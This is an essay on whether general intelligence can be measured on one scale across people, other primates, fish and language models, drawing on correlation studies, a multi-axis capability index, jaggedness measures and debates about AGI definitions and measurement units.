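Test scores can correlate strongly even if training one skill doesn't improve the others. Suppose that reasoning and memory correlate at 0.5, and half of a large group, chosen at random, takes a course that raises memory by half a standard deviation and leaves reasoning unchanged. Across the whole group, the correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Nearly all of the correlation comes from differences that people had before the course, such as their genes, health and schooling. Similarly, grip and leg strength correlate, although leg presses do little to improve grip.

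Language models differ mainly in their pretraining and later training, and developers can change both by large amounts. Chinchilla learned from almost five times as much text as Gopher. No school could give a child five times as many lessons, and in the studies of school reforms, an extra year of compulsory schooling added only about 2 IQ points. Pretraining may therefore raise most scores at once in a way that has no close equivalent in people, whether it improves one general ability or thousands of separate ones.

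Narrow training can also damage a model's other abilities, which it doesn't seem to do in people. In the corrected results for cognitive training, the average effects on distant tests were all between −0.03 and 0.02 standard deviations, so people who practised memory exercises didn't lose other abilities. The model that learned maths by imitation, however, lost more than a third of its instruction-following score. Adjusting a model's parameters for one task can disrupt other tasks that use the same parameters, so a company that retrains a model on its own problems needs to retest the skills it didn't train.

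## Animals, people and AI systems on one scale

Evidence that some people are smarter than others doesn't automatically support the claim that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, or that new AI models are smarter than old ones, because a correlation between groups can differ from the correlation within them. Large species of mammal tend to live longer than small ones, for example, but large dogs tend to die younger than small dogs. Similarly, species that are good at one mental task could be good at most others even if individuals within each species showed no such pattern.

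### Comparing species

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared 62 primate species without testing any animals. They searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research for reports of primates solving problems in new ways, learning from one another, using tools or getting at hidden food. They took reports of deception from an existing collection. Well-studied species get more reports, so the researchers adjusted for the number of articles about each species.

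All ten correlations between the five behaviours were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74, and the first principal component explained 65% of the variance. But related species inherit much of their behaviour from common ancestors, so they aren't fully independent cases, just as retrained copies of one AI model aren't. When Reader and colleagues corrected for this, the first component's share fell to 53%. That corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.41, almost the same as in the Wechsler table.

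Observers may also be quicker to notice cleverness in apes than in lemurs. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out the great apes. The species' overall scores also correlated at 0.60 with laboratory performance for the 18 kinds of primate with both measures.

In the resulting ranking, species more closely related to humans didn't consistently score higher. Apes had the highest average, but the averages for African and Asian monkeys, American monkeys, and lemurs and their relatives didn't differ significantly. Capuchins, macaques and baboons scored highly, and probably evolved their abilities separately from apes and from one another.

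A single ranking works well for primates partly because they can all take similar tests. *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (Deaner and colleagues, 2006) points out that most primates rely heavily on sight and have good control of their hands. Fish and language models have no hands, so they can't take tests that require them.

Even for people and chimpanzees, the ranking can depend on the test. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes experiments in which chimpanzees did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on tasks about the physical world, but much worse on social tasks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes.

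Adult humans would beat chimpanzees on nearly any mental test people are likely to write, so it is safe to call humans "smarter" than chimpanzees. The word is less useful for comparing a macaque with a chimpanzee. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of research on animal minds, recommends comparing species on specific capacities that researchers can define and measure.

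### Comparing animals of the same species

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. In one, a monkey had to reach around a transparent barrier to get a piece of cereal instead of grabbing straight for it. In another, the experimenter hid food behind the same screen five times, then hid it behind a different one while the monkey watched.

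The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. They imply that the factor accounts for only about 13% of the variance and that a typical correlation between two tasks is about 0.12. The loadings are all positive, but this isn't evidence for a general factor, because the researchers calculated each one as the square root of a share of variance, which made a negative loading impossible.

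A better test is whether one ranking of the monkeys predicts which of two monkeys scores higher. The ranking was right for 64.5% of the pairs that didn't tie. Some of that success is automatic, since the ranking came from the same results, but only 2.4% of simulations with random scores did as well. So the tamarins probably do have a weak general factor. In a similar analysis of primate genera, a single ranking was right for 85% of pairs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that general ability varies more between kinds of primate than between individual tamarins.

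Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different mental tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287). If we pick two animals at random, the one that does better on one task also does better on another about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% for people taking two parts of the Wechsler test.

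These correlations are weak, but that can be hard to see when animals take only a few tests. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, cites reports that a general factor explains 30% to 60% of the variance in animals, which looks similar to the figures for people. But if animals take five tests that all correlate with each other at 0.185, the first component will account for 35% of the variance.

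Animal tests may also be less reliable than human ones, because an animal can be frightened, bored or not hungry. If the typical test had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would raise the average correlation from 0.185 to 0.37. The low average could therefore reflect poor measurement as much as a real difference between animals and people.

Results also differ between species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in pigeons and say that mice and some other birds show one too. Esther Herrmann and Josep Call (2012) looked for chimpanzees that did consistently well, but found clusters of abilities instead.

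The clearest negative result comes from cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish. In *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) caught 80 females on the Great Barrier Reef and gave them four tasks. The fish failed one, which tested whether they could keep track of a hidden object. The other three involved unlearning a rule, swimming around an obstacle and choosing between different numbers of squares. The correlations between scores on these three tasks were all close to zero.

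Aellen and colleagues therefore argue that having a brain doesn't automatically produce a general factor, and suggest that the larger brains of mammals and birds may combine information differently. This is a broad conclusion to draw from three tasks and one species. With about 70 fish, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.2, about the average for other animals, though it's less likely that all three true correlations are that high.

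In primates, the evidence for a general factor is stronger between species than within them. This supports using the word "smarter" to compare species that differ greatly, as long as the tests suit them all. But we can't infer from it whether a monkey that is good with tools is also better than others of its species at counting.

### Why one axis can't order both people and models

No single ranking can describe how AI models and people differ. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on it. On the hardest set of GPQA science questions, highly educated people from outside the question's field score about 22%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Many models show the reverse pattern, scoring higher on these questions than on ARC-AGI.

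The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number for ability and assumes that higher ability means a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a person is better at puzzles and a model is better at science, the person's ability would have to be both higher and lower than the model's. An earlier attempt to put people on the index avoided the problem by leaving out benchmarks that people find easy.

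A September 2026 extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities instead. Each benchmark has four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which can't be negative and determine how much each ability counts. It also has a difficulty d and a guessing score g, such as 25% for questions with four options. The expected score for a test-taker with abilities θ₁ to θ₄ is

g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

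Suppose a person has an ability of 1.5 for puzzles and −1 for science, and an AI model has −0.5 and 2. If a puzzle benchmark depends only on puzzle ability, with a loading of 2, a difficulty of zero and no guessing, the person should score 95% and the AI model 27%. On a similar science benchmark with four-option questions that can be guessed, the person should score 34% and the AI model 99%. Two axes can therefore place the person ahead on one benchmark and the AI model ahead on the other.

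The formula adds the abilities up, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The developers also tried a version in which each benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

They fitted nine human groups alongside the models, from average people to committees of experts. They then named the axes after the benchmarks most closely tied to them. These were the results at the end of August 2026:

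| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, hazardous biology and chemistry, research-level maths | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
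| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but only older models took these tests |

Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on the science axis, including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The benchmarks reward wide recall, and even people with PhDs in chemistry score only 43% on the hazardous chemistry questions, compared with 81% for the best model.

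Four axes fit the data much better than one. The developers estimated the probability each version would give to each score if that score were left out of the data, then added up the logarithms of those probabilities. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than with three. Only about 50 of the scores belong to people, so much of the improvement probably comes from differences between AI models. That fits Zhu's finding that several factors predict benchmark scores somewhat better than an average does.

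The positions of people and models on the axes are less certain, because the table of scores is 94% empty. The average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes.

To get one set, the developers required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, so the results aren't evidence that experts are better than generalists at everything. They also required committees to be at least as good as their members, and nudged each new model in a family to be better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis. In those runs, the best models were worse than the average person at puzzles but were about to pass every human group on agentic tasks.

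Some of the human scores are also based on very few people. One puzzle benchmark used three volunteers, and a maths benchmark used one computer science student to represent skilled generalists. Four axes are clearly better than one, but the data don't show that there are exactly four, or exactly where people stand on them.

### Jagged abilities and strong correlations

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring how "jagged", or uneven, a model's abilities are by comparing them with people's. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation, and limit the result to between −3 and 3 to reduce the effect of extreme scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above the human average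 on every task has an index of zero.

They give an example with two of Google's models:

| Model | Competition maths | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above the human average | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 75%, while the human average in this comparison was 64%. (ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports 77% for a sample of online workers.) Gemini therefore became less jagged as it improved. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the average person scores 60%. Human panels score nearly 100%, but a panel gets credit for any puzzle that at least two members solve, so its score isn't what one person could achieve.

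The index depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The maths average comes from students good enough to enter a selective competition, while the puzzle average comes from a broader group. If the comparison were with ordinary adults, both models would be further ahead in maths, so they would look more jagged.

Models can be jagged in this sense and still have a strong general factor. Suppose three models get these scores, in standard deviations from the human average:

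| | Maths | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | −3 |
| Model B | 1 | −2 |
| Model C | 2 | −1 |

The correlation between maths and puzzles is 1, since the model that is better at one is always better at the other. Yet every model is three standard deviations better at maths than at puzzles, which gives each a jaggedness index of 1.5. The correlation doesn't reflect strengths or weaknesses that all the models share, because calculating it removes their average on each benchmark. Comparing the models with people keeps them in.

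Language models learn mostly from text, so they can easily share a weakness in vision. If their scores on different tests have strong positive correlations, a buyer can use those scores to predict which model is likely to be better at a new task, but not whether any of them can do it as well as a person.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that jaggedness is a reason to stop ranking minds on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks as we do. AI systems are "strange" because their design and history differ from ours, so we should expect them to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would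 make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model of progress, in which AI climbs from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. They object that human level is a vague standard that keeps changing, and that it favours whatever our species is good at. People can't detect electric fields in water, for example, but nobody counts that against their general intelligence. More fundamentally, they argue that there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. Any single score is therefore arbitrary, because equally reasonable weights would give a different one.

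How much the weights matter depends on the correlations. Suppose two researchers each measure general ability by averaging m tests, with no test in common, and every pair of tests correlates at r. The two averages then correlate at

mr/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With six tests each, this is 0.94 for the AI benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac studied, where the average r was 0.73, 0.81 for people if r is 0.42, as in the Wechsler table, and 0.58 for animals at Poirier's average r of 0.185. So the choice of tests has little effect on a ranking of language models but a large effect on a ranking of tamarins. If a ranking includes both people and models, someone can put either group on top by choosing mostly puzzles or mostly science questions.

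Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses less information when correlations are strong. But they rely on Howard Gardner's claim that human skills correlate poorly, and human test scores contradict that claim. Their objection works against a single scale for all minds, but much less well against IQ for people or a capability index for language models.

Some critics of image-recognition systems point to pictures with changes too small for people to see that make a system mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these pictures with optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack intelligence. They are equally wary of reading much into an AI system's high score on an IQ test.

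### A definition of AGI that uses human abilities

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored AI systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, with each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories.

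This definition has the advantage of producing a profile as well as a total. It also doesn't require the ten abilities to correlate in machines. Morris and colleagues consider ten to twenty categories a convenient number, because fewer could hide important gaps and more would be hard to take in.

They also warn that researchers who use human categories may overlook abilities that people don't have, and that high scores on such tests may not carry over to practical work.

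A further problem is that psychologists found the categories by studying differences in people's test scores, so a skill that nearly everyone has can't appear as a factor. A system could therefore score 100% and still lack some ability that people take for granted.

The total can mislead too. A system that scores 90% on every ability and one that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, memory, both get 90% overall, but the second could never learn a colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Morris and colleagues prefer to think of AGI as a floor, the lowest level among a system's abilities. The floor is 90% for the first system and zero for the second.

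### Does "twice as capable" mean anything?

Even where a single ranking works, it may not show how far apart the test-takers are. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that one axis works fairly well among people and another among language models, though he thinks the two correlate poorly. His main objection is that neither axis has equal units. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not 50% better.

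Celsius has equal intervals, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because Celsius, unlike Kelvin, has no true zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero either, so it can't show that one AI system is twice as capable as another. Lewis argues that the index's equal intervals come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose.

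To see why, suppose three models have index values of 130, 140 and 150, and replace each value C with a new ability

A = 2^((C − 130)/10)

The models now have abilities of 1, 2 and 4. If we convert each benchmark's difficulty D to a new value B in the same way, the expected score becomes

1/(1 + (B/A)^k)

where k is the benchmark's old slope multiplied by 10/ln 2. This formula predicts exactly the same scores as the original. On the old scale the two steps between models were equal, but on the new one the second step is twice as large as the first. The benchmark results can't tell us which scale is right.

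The problem is easy to see in time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3, while the progress from one minute to 293 added 8.2.

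Lewis finds it implausible that ability grows in proportion to time horizons. He argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so time horizons could grow exponentially while ability rises linearly. He also doubts that the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024 was real. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the reasoning skills that developers had just begun to train. He says this explanation is far from conclusive because progress may also have sped up.

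Some performances have natural units. Running 100 metres in half the time means running twice as fast, and going from lifting 50 kilograms to 60 is the same increase as going from 60 to 70. But kilograms measure one lift, and there is no fixed way to convert them into chin-ups, so "twice as strong overall" is nearly as unclear as "twice as intelligent". Claims about order and the rank correlations that Epoch AI calculated between benchmarks don't need equal units.

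Lewis also thinks we can sometimes compare gaps, if one is much larger than the other. To do more than that, researchers would need a theory of intelligence, which nobody has yet. Physicists had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly as it warms, and physicists needed a theory of heat to get a scale that didn't depend on the liquid.
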